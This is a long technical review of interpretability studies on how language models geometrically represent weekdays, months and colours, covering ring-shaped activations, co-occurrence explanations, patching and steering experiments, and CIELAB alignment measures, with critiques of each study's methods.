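This is a stronger test of shape than a picture because the researcher has to commit to a formula, fit the horseshoe to the same data, and score both on prompts not used in the fitting. It is weaker in one respect, since the linear map learns from the labels, as any probe does, while the autoencoder and the grouping of its features used none.

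Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. These results are for dates in four instruction-tuned models. The "stepwise circle" measures distance along the ring instead of straight across it.

| Model | Circle | Stepwise circle | Semicircle | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.27 | 2.21 | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.21 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.86 | 2.35 | 2.74 | 2.40 |
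| Gemma 2 2B | 2.61 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 2.01 |

The circle fits best every time, but only slightly better than the semicircle. For Llama-3.2-3B, the circle's stress is about 0.10 and the semicircle's is about 0.12. A shape in which every date is equally far from every other fits far worse, with a stress of about 0.63 for the same model.

For most of the tasks, ordinary cross-validation found no statistically significant difference between the best shape and the next two or three. The researchers separated them by drawing 500 random resamples of the data, which shows that the ranking is stable for these prompts. Resampling doesn't make the gaps any larger, though, and a small p-value is easy to get here because a researcher can always draw more resamples.

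The raw scores are also hard to compare fairly. Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels as a null model, and the circle still scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on dates. On another task, where the semicircle was the best shape, the semicircle scored only 0.48 to 0.74 after shuffling. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the circle seems to score 0.1 to 0.3 higher even with shuffled labels, which is about as large as its lead over the semicircle in the table. The researchers shuffled the labels only for each task's winning shape, and doing so for every shape would make the comparison fairer. The scores are good evidence that the model arranges dates in order along a curve, but much weaker evidence that the curve closes.

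### Why ordinary text produces a circle

Word co-occurrence is a more serious alternative explanation for the circle than chance. Static word embeddings, which are learned from co-occurrence, reproduced much of the map of the world. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ring also follows from how often the weekday or month words occur near one another.

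They start with a table of associations between words. For words *i* and *j*, the entry is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is how often the two words occur near each other and P_i P_j is how often they would by chance. Static embeddings such as Word2Vec are approximately a compressed version of this table. The compression keeps its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that comes back unchanged except for a constant factor when the table multiplies it. That factor is the eigenvalue, and the lists with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the table.

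Suppose the association between two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are. In this invented example, it is 1 for a day with itself, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for weekdays that are one, two and three days apart.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tue | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
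| Thu | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fri | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sun | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

The table is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

Number the days from 0 to 6, let θ = 2π/7, and try the list whose entry for day *j* is cos(θj). When the table multiplies this list, the days *d* steps before and after day *j* have the same weight, and their cosines add up to

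cos(θ(j − d)) + cos(θ(j + d)) = 2 cos(θd) cos(θj)

Every term therefore contains cos(θj), and the result for day *j* is

[1 + 2(0.6 cos θ + 0.3 cos 2θ + 0.2 cos 3θ)] cos(θj) ≈ 1.25 cos(θj)

So the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.25. The same argument works for sin(θj), with the same eigenvalue. Using the two lists as coordinates puts day *j* at (cos θj, sin θj), so the seven days lie on a circle in calendar order.

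Waves that complete two or three cycles a week are also eigenvectors, as is the constant vector, which gives every day the same number. The constant vector has the largest eigenvalue, but it can't be used to tell the days apart, and subtracting the average removes it.

| Eigenvectors | Eigenvalue | Share of the variation among days | Order around the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.20 | none | none |
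| One wave per week (sine and cosine) | 1.25 | 66% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| Two waves per week | 0.44 | 23% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| Three waves per week | 0.20 | 11% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

A plot of the two-wave pair would also show a perfect ring, but with the days in the wrong order. The pair that puts them in calendar order comes first because the association between two days falls smoothly as the interval between them grows.

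Karkada and colleagues prove this in general and check the assumption for months in English Wikipedia. The association between two months depends mainly on the interval between them and falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. Static embeddings computed from the same text and the activations of Gemma 2 2B both had the predicted shape. The main exception in the static embeddings was May, which was off the ring because "may" is also a verb. May was also out of place in Gemma when the prompt was only the month's name. When the name followed the words "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer, a correction from context that static embeddings can't make.

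Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve that looks like a horseshoe in its two largest components. This explains why years appeared circular in GPT-2. The static embeddings had the predicted curve, with small kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length.

The theory may also explain why the competing shapes score so close together. Karkada and colleagues show that a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate position along a straight scale, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. A linear map can therefore partly unroll a ring into a line if the activations also contain the faster waves. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may build several valid representations of the same dates, but one ring with its smaller, faster waves could be enough to give the line and the semicircle fairly good scores.

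### Removing the months from each other's company

The months still formed a ring in the right order after Karkada and colleagues removed the direct associations between them. They were testing whether the ring comes from passages that mention several months together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in practice they edited the table of associations, setting all the entries between months to zero, the value expected by chance. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

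The information comes from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August. The ring reappeared when the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still with no associations between months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

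In their mathematical model of this effect, each seasonal word is most frequent at its own time of year. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words, while the deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is. Compression also matters, because an embedding with as many numbers as there are words can reproduce the deleted entries, but a smaller one keeps the broad seasonal pattern and loses the exceptions.

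The result shows that, at least for static embeddings, the ring does not depend on lists of months. But deleting whole sentences would also remove some of the associations between months and seasonal words, and nobody retrained a language model on the reduced text.

### When the circle disappears

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar explanation by training small autoencoders, networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Because the researchers chose the words, they knew exactly what the network had to represent.

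A network that represents 10,000 words with 1,000 numbers has to make words share directions, so reading one word picks up interference from others. Prieto and colleagues found that this interference can help when words are correlated, whereas earlier work had mostly treated it as noise for the network to suppress. "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, so the presence of one helps reconstruct the other. The months formed a ring both in the raw data and in the directions the network learned for them. A decoder using only weighted sums could still recover which months were present, with an R² of 0.98.

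Whether the ring appears depends on how tightly the network has to compress. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six numbers to represent the features arranged them in a circle. With six to ten numbers, they put the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve they gave each feature its own direction. In the Wikipedia networks, too, the months' directions became nearly independent as the available space grew, while the first ten Roman numerals were still in order. A language model has a few thousand numbers per layer to represent a far larger collection of words and concepts, so it has to compress too, though it is hard to say how tightly.

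The circle is a real property of the activations, and it should appear in any model that compresses ordinary text tightly enough. It is a good test of whether a method can find a circle that is there, but poor evidence that a model understands how the calendar works, because a table of word counts produces it too.

Such shapes can also come from the task a network is trained on. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. It still learned coordinates, because the task required them, and a probe recovered the positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, form circles for the same reason. A ring in a language model could therefore come from correlations in the text, from a task the model has learned, or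 from both, and rings from either source look alike in a plot.

One result from Tiblias and colleagues does go beyond fixed associations. They kept the same kind of sentences about people and dates but changed the final question. When the question was who acted first, a circle best fitted the activations at the end of the prompt. When the question was who was the only person to act in a given season, four separate clusters, one for each season, fitted best. A static vector for "January" would be the same for both questions, so it could not explain the difference.

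## Whether the model computes with the calendar circle

Adding angles on a circle of months is an easy way to answer "What month is six months after August?" If the months are 30 degrees apart and January is at 30, August is at 240. Six months is half a turn, or 180 degrees, which brings the total to 420. That is a full turn plus 60, and February is at 60. Questions that run past December need no extra step, because January follows December on the circle.

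A network could do this rotation with the standard formula for adding angles,

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and the matching one for sines. Small networks that learn nothing but modular addition do use methods of this kind, as Engels and colleagues point out. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), researchers expected large language models to use their circles for sums about weekdays and months too.

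### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues gave language models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B completed 29. On 144 similar prompts about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but got only 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts right, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

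To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers trained a probe to read a day's position on it from the activations at the day's name. They then replaced Monday's position with, say, Friday's, and set everything else in the activations at that point to its average over all the prompts. This left the position on the circle as the later layers' only information about which day the prompt had named. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a Friday prompt. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

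The plane that the sparse autoencoder found without labels also worked. Engels and colleagues measured success by subtracting the score the model gave the new answer from the score it gave the original, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the difference averaged −2.58 with the trained probe and −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane. When they reused both at layer 6 without retraining, the probe had almost no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32.

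This is good evidence that the models read the named day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add by rotating around it. A model that converted Friday to a number and then added two would respond to the replacement the same way. Engels and colleagues also found the *answer* on a circle, in later layers at the end of the prompt, and suggested that the model might use something like the angle formula. But a model that calculated the answer some other way and then converted it to a weekday could also have that circle.

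### Addition in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock, with intervals of up to two full cycles, and also gave it plain sums such as 6+8=.

They first had to find where the activations carry each part of the question. For this they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions that carries one variable. Suppose the model is answering "two months after April", and the researchers also have its activations for "six months after October". If some set of directions carries the named month, copying the values along those directions from the October run should change the answer to December, which is two months after October. The new activations are

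**h** = **h**ₒ + **R**(**R**ᵀ**h**_c − **R**ᵀ**h**ₒ)

where **h**ₒ comes from the April question, **h**_c comes from the October question, and the columns of **R** are the directions. Training adjusts **R** until as many copies as possible give the predicted answer. The model's own weights stay fixed.

For questions about months, copying eight directions out of 4,096 was enough. At the end of the prompt, just before the neurons of layer 18, copying the month gave the predicted answer for 93.4% of test pairs, and copying the interval did so for 97.5%. Just after those neurons, copying the month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but copying the answer worked for 85.2% of pairs. The searches for weekdays, hours and plain sums all identified the same layer. The test pairs are a weak check on overfitting because they reuse the month questions that the model answers correctly, of which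 there are fewer than 200.

If layer 18 rotated August around a circle of twelve months, there should be such a circle in that layer at the end of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues trained the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues and found the circle at the month's name in every layer. At the end of the prompt, they couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the answer had formed. This is weak evidence against the rotation by itself, because the probes searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most, and Engels and colleagues had found the answer's circle in Mistral only after subtracting other information.

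Copying activations between different tasks, or patching, is a much stronger test. Feucht and colleagues copied activations at layer 18 from the sum 6+8= into questions about months, using only the directions they had already found for the two tasks. They predicted that the model would answer February, the second month, because 14 − 12 = 2, and it did. Over many such sums, their predictions were right at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the predictions were right about as often as the model answers equivalent questions correctly without patching.

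They also copied activations in the other direction, from month questions into plain sums. For example, activations from "six months after August" made the model complete a sum with 14. After more than 60% of these copies, the model produced the predicted number or, oddly, that number plus 100, and it never produced the name of a month.

The extra 100 makes sense given how language models represent numbers. Earlier studies found that the models place a number on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for instance, a number's last digit determines its position. The table compares positions on some of these circles with positions on a circle of months.

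| Sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Circle of months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | March |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 15 | March |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | February |
| 114 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | June |

The model calculates with the circles of decimal arithmetic rather than the circle of months. On a circle of months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so activations copied from two questions with those sums should lead to the same number, but they consistently led to different ones. The numbers 14 and 114 are far apart on a circle of months but have the same position on all six decimal circles, because their periods divide 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums are always small.

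The researchers then trained probes to find these circles in plain sums and used them to steer answers about the calendar. "Four months after March" corresponds to the sum 4 + 3 = 7, so setting the activations to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering worked on average for months, weekdays and hours, but the researchers had to place the activations ten times as far from the centre of each circle as usual, and steering had little effect on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Patching is better evidence because it uses values the model itself produced.

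Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons whose output overlaps most with the directions for the answer to a plain sum, and chose the cutoff by eye. They set these neurons' activations to zero, and in a separate run did the same to all the other neurons in the layer. The calendar questions in these runs have intervals of up to one cycle.

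| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons at zero | All others in the layer at zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Accuracy without the 28 neurons is still well above chance, so other parts of the model contribute. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron in the period-10 group pushes the activations in its own direction on the circle, with a strength that depends on the two numbers, and the combined push points to the last digit of the sum. Two neurons have period 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. When the researchers switched off only those two, probability moved from the right month to the months next to it.

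The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Its accuracy on months fell from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger ones. If it rotated around a circle, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. When it answered incorrectly, as for "twenty months after October", copying its activations into a plain sum still revealed the correct total in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had apparently added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, such as 30 into June.

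The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because larger sums also tend to involve longer intervals. With the prompts that Engels and colleagues used, Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 month questions, even though 78 of them run past December. Either that model uses a different method or it is better at the final conversion.

The results for weekdays are the least consistent. The patching results fit only if the model counts Monday as 5 instead of 1, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers weekdays. Their evidence that the model uses the 28 neurons for weekdays doesn't depend on the numbering.

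None of this contradicts the results of the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the name of the day or month, in layers before the addition. The model could use a circle there to identify the month in the question, and later layers could convert that month to a number. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 back into February. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so a question such as how many months there are from July to September might involve a different method.

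### Steering along a fitted curve

A model could use the ring without rotating around it, for instance by moving gradually from one day to the next as its answer changes. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether moving along the ring changes the output in an orderly way. They also used Llama-3.1-8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

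For each day, they averaged the activations in layer 28 of 32 at the end of the prompt, across all the questions whose answer was that day. They then drew a smooth closed curve, a cubic spline, through the seven resulting points. They steered from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the output probabilities at each step.

Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, which cuts across the inside of the ring, it jumped between days that are not adjacent. Near the middle of some straight paths in the four tasks tested, words unrelated to the task received more probability than any possible answer.

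The output probabilities form a ring too. When the model answers Monday, it gives more probability to Sunday and Tuesday than to Thursday, according to Goodfire's *manifold steering*, a summary from the company where many of the researchers work. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through these probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. For weekdays, steering along the ring scored 0.34 on a measure of how far the outputs strayed from their normal curve, while steering in a straight line scored 0.93.

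They also ran the test backwards, choosing a path along the curve of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, but the resulting path bent towards the ring. Its R² against the ring was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

These results are strong evidence that a straight line is the wrong path for steering between weekdays, but weaker evidence that the points between two days represent anything in the model. In layer 28, the activations at the end of the prompt are close to determining the next word, so a point halfway between the averages for Monday and Tuesday may simply produce a mixture of the two outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer to make sure the model had finished computing the ring.

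They found a clearer case of meaningful intermediate points in a small model that predicts video of a car on a hill. Steering along a fitted curve made the model predict images of the car at positions between the start and the end. These positions are easier to interpret than a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

### What lies between two weekdays

The seven weekday points don't determine the curve between them, so researchers have to choose how to draw it. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that points all along such a curve correspond to meaningful values of the concept. They tested this assumption for weekdays and concluded that the ring behaves more like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

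Their first experiment used everyday sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activations at the day's name around the fitted ring in equal steps, starting in layer 2, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays, so a plot of the total change looks like a staircase.

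They also measured sensitivity more directly with the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in layer 28 changes when each number in layer 2 changes slightly. Earlier research had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie where small changes have little effect. Here, sensitivity had seven low points, one at each weekday. These low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

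The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. For movement along the ring, sensitivity was 3.71 times as high at points between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.68 times in Mistral 7B, and 1.34 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The spokes are clear in Llama and Mistral 7B, but GPT-2 XL shows a difference only along the ring.

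Low sensitivity is indirect evidence, so the researchers also looked for inputs that would put activations between the days. Time of day is the natural candidate. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activations towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves them towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the model represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences stating a clock time and a day. The activations shifted in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented the whole week continuously, with noon at the centre of each day, 11 p.m. would be at least 20 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

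They then checked whether the small shift matters, using unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations up to halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (72 seconds). Moving them equally far along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama represents and uses the time of day, but not through the position on the ring.

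Perhaps the space between two days represents uncertainty about which one is right. Gupta and colleagues used sentences ranging from "always" on one day and "never" on the other to "sometimes" on both, as in "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Thursday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring along one of the two days' spokes. When the days were equally likely, the activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain, but no further from the nearest spoke.

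Averaging over all these sentences would have been misleading, because the average of two separate clusters can fall in an empty space between them. The researchers therefore analysed the clusters separately. But the clusters were too close together to separate cleanly for neighbouring days, the pairs for which a continuous ring would be most plausible.

Finally, they looked at ordinary web text, in case it contained an intermediate value they hadn't thought of. They collected 49,678 excerpts ending in a weekday, used about a third to find the plane of the ring, and studied the rest. At first, points seemed to fill the gaps between days. A point was typically 0.65 times the ring's radius from its day's centre, not much less than the 0.90 times the radius that separated neighbouring days.

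But a shift that affects all seven days equally isn't movement around the ring. The researchers removed such shifts by replacing the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracting the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the apparent filling came from the surrounding text shifting the whole ring.

### Why steering can look smooth or abrupt

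In the same model, Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes and Gupta and colleagues saw steps. The difference seems to come mainly from how many layers remain after the intervention. After steering in layer 2, more than two dozen layers remain, and they increasingly amplify changes between days more than changes near a day. A point slightly off Monday can therefore have almost the same effect as Monday itself. After steering in layer 28, only a few layers remain, so a gradual change in the activations leads fairly directly to a gradual change in the output.

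Gupta and colleagues confirmed the difference with the weekday questions from the earlier study. Steering at the day's name in layer 2 produced steps, while steering at the end of the prompt in layer 28 produced a smooth change. The two interventions differ in both layer and position, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes. But in the everyday sentences, the contrast between days and gaps also grew from layer to layer after a single intervention in layer 2, which supports the depth explanation.

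The researchers don't dispute that the weekdays form a circle, and they acknowledge several limits to their own results. Weekdays have only seven values, so they may be unusually likely to form separate states. The model's scores for the weekday names account for part of the sensitivity pattern, although seven peaks remain without them. Low sensitivity may not reliably identify normal activations. Some of the high sensitivity between days could also come from the path of the fitted curve, which is the same kind that Wurgaft and colleagues used.

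For weekdays and months, matching the known shape did not settle how the model calculates or what lies between the points. The ring at a month's name would look the same in a model that rotates it and in one that converts the month to a number and adds. The calendar gives the correct order of the days but has no entries between them, so we can't use it to check whether a point between two days corresponds to anything. A concept that varies continuously would be a fairer test of the space between the points, and Gupta and colleagues suggest colour.

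## Colours and perceptual colour space

Unlike the calendar, colour has right answers for the points between its named values, because people can compare a shade between green and blue with its neighbours. The reference also comes from experiments on human vision, not from the model or its training text.

### CIELAB and the Munsell chips

The usual reference is CIELAB, a colour space from the International Commission on Illumination, or CIE. It gives every colour three coordinates: L* for lightness, a* for its position between green and red, and b* for its position between blue and yellow. The definition by the CIE (2020) starts from X, Y and Z, three measurements of light that reflect the sensitivity of an average human eye, and divides each by its value for white:

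L* = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

a* = 500 [f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ)]

b* = 200 [f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ)]

The function f is a cube root, except for very dark colours. The cube root is there because people notice a small change in the amount of light more easily in dim light. A grey surface that reflects 18% of the light has an L* of 49.5, about halfway between black at 0 and white at 100.

The CIE introduced the space in 1976 because equal distances in earlier spaces did not correspond to equally noticeable differences. The original formula for the difference between two colours, ΔE, is the straight-line distance between their points. Formulas from 1994 and 2000 adjust that distance. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2026) compared all three formulas with the smallest differences that eight people could detect, using about 12,000 judgments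 from each person. The 1976 formula matched the measurements poorly, while the newer ones came much closer. For large differences, such as red against green, perceived similarity may not behave like straight-line distance.

Researchers usually sample the space with Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples ordered by hue, lightness and saturation. Most naming studies use a chart of 330 chips. The distances between chips come from CIELAB. To test a language model, researchers also need to know which colour a word stands for, so they ask people to name the chips. These names make the reference partly dependent on language.

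### Colour words in early language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way CIELAB arranges colours. This is plausible, because research they cite shows that people blind from birth have a good understanding of which colours are similar.

They used a dataset in which 51 Americans named each of the 330 chips in their own words, and kept the 18 most common terms. Each term's position in CIELAB was the average position of the chips people had given that name. They then put each term into 366 sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and averaged the models' activations.

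Their first test compared two tables of similarities using Kendall's rank correlation. For CIELAB they computed similarity as exp(−0.001 d²), where d is the distance between two colours. This gives 0.90 at a distance of 10, 0.08 at 50 and almost nothing at 100, so once two colours look entirely different, moving them further apart barely changes their similarity. The second test trained a linear map to predict each chip's coordinates, and subtracted the score the same procedure reached with shuffled coordinates. As baselines they used fastText's static vectors and plain counts of which words occur near each colour term.

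| Representation | Similarity tables, best layer | Similarity tables, average layer | Linear map, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | (one layer only) | 0.72 |
| Word counts, three-word window | 0.17 | (one layer only) | 0.71 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the colour space markedly better than the simple baselines, but the similarity tables hardly support this. BERT's best layer scores 0.01 higher than fastText, but it is the best of several layers, while fastText has only one score. BERT's average layer scores lower than fastText.

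The linear map has a different problem, which is that it could score well even if the vectors for the colour terms held no information about colour. A chip isn't a word, so the researchers represented each chip by mixing the vectors of its names. If 30 people called a chip green and 21 called it blue, its vector was 30/51 of the green vector plus 21/51 of the blue one. Even if the 18 terms had random vectors, a linear map could send each vector to the average colour of its term, and the chip would land between green and blue in the right proportion. The geometry would then come from how people named the chips. Shuffling the coordinates doesn't reveal this, because it also breaks the link between the chips and their names. The influence of the naming data probably explains why the scores vary so little, from 0.70 for the weakest word counts to 0.78 for ELECTRA. Random vectors for the colour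 terms would have been a better null model.

Cool colours aligned worst, especially the chips that people usually call green or blue. Abdou and colleagues connect this with a finding that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because important objects are more often warm-coloured than their backgrounds. But a chip's result correlated only weakly (0.12 to 0.17) with how hard the chip is to identify from its names. Part of the pattern may arise because green and blue cover large areas of the chart. All the chips that everyone calls green get the same vector, so no map can separate them. That can't be the whole explanation, because warm colours also did better in the similarity tables, where each term counts once.

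In newer models the colour wheel is visible without any training on colour labels. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reduced the output of an OpenAI text-embedding model to three dimensions and found that the colours formed a rough loop from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red.

### Colour descriptions in ten languages

Abdou and colleagues tested only single English words. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, measured how closely every layer matches CIELAB in five text-only models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and in PaliGemma2, which also takes images. They used three datasets, all with CIELAB coordinates:

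- 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green"
- 21,364 more inventive names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night"
- 122 Munsell chips

At each layer they averaged the activations over all the pieces of a description, then compared the result with CIELAB by centred kernel alignment:

1. Compute the distance D(i, j) between every pair of descriptions, once from the activations and once from CIELAB.
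2. Turn each distance into a similarity, exp(−D(i, j)²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance in that table.
3. Centre each table by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average.
4. Divide each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
5. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products.

Identical patterns of similarity score 1. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number makes no difference.

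Alignment was weak everywhere, highest near the input and lower by the output. Loyola and colleagues report a fall of about 80%, though it varies considerably between models. The table gives their scores for up to 1,000 plain English descriptions. The last column shows the fall when they used random samples of 122 descriptions, to match the number of Munsell chips.

| Model | Peak score | Peak layer | Final layer | Fall | Fall with 122 descriptions |
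|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.204 | 1 | 0.042 | 79% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.215 | 1 | 0.095 | 56% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.211 | 0 | 0.071 | 66% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.223 | 0 | 0.046 | 79% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0 | 0.024 | 88% | 61% |

Loyola and colleagues describe perceptual structure that appears in the early to intermediate layers and fades as the later layers specialise in predicting the next word. But in three of the five models, this structure peaks at layer 0, before any processing. Layer 0 holds one fixed vector for each piece of text, so its average is a static word embedding. By this measure, the later layers of those three models never improve on the colour geometry present at layer 0.

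Much of the alignment comes from basic colour terms, the eleven common words such as "red", "green" and "grey" (with a few additions for Korean and Russian). In the four models tested on all the English plain descriptions, alignment peaked at 0.31 to 0.40 for the 2,916 descriptions that contain such a term, and at 0.07 to 0.10 for the 1,761 that don't, such as "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues take this to mean that perceptual structure emerges mainly when the wording names a standard category. Shared words could be a simpler explanation, since two descriptions containing "green" share a vector at layer 0 and usually refer to similar colours. A baseline that records only which colour words two descriptions share would show how much of the alignment comes from this overlap.

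They also trained linear probes on six colour tasks. The best accuracy for telling warm colours from cool ones was 96.7%, in layer 6 of Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. They report that probes do best where alignment is highest, but in the table above Mistral's alignment peaked at layer 0, not layer 6. Their headline correlation of 0.70 between alignment and accuracy comes from one model on one dataset. Of the 120 correlations they computed, 12.5% were statistically significant. They call these results functional but leave interventions to future work.

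### Feeding the reference in as activations

Loyola and colleagues tested the measuring procedure itself by feeding in the CIELAB coordinates as if they were a model's activations. The coordinates have to match the distances computed from them, so the score should be high. It was, and shuffled or random data scored near zero. The check would have revealed a mismatch in units or in the order of the items. It takes little effort and is worth doing with any known structure.

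It can miss a serious problem, though, which arises because CIELAB has three coordinates while a layer of a language model has thousands. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared tables of random numbers for 1,024 items, with 10 to 250,000 numbers per item. Only corrected versions of centered kernel alignment reliably showed that the tables were unrelated. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), the uncorrected score rose when the researchers shuffled the data.

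The diagonal of each similarity table, which compares every colour with itself, can raise the score even when a model has no information about which colours are alike. Suppose a model puts every colour equally far from every other. Its table has 1 on the diagonal and exp(−½), or 0.61, everywhere else. Centring leaves positive values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. CIELAB's table also has its largest values on the diagonal, so the two tables partly match. If the colours are normally distributed in CIELAB, this model scores about 0.2 with 122 colours and about 0.04 with 4,677.

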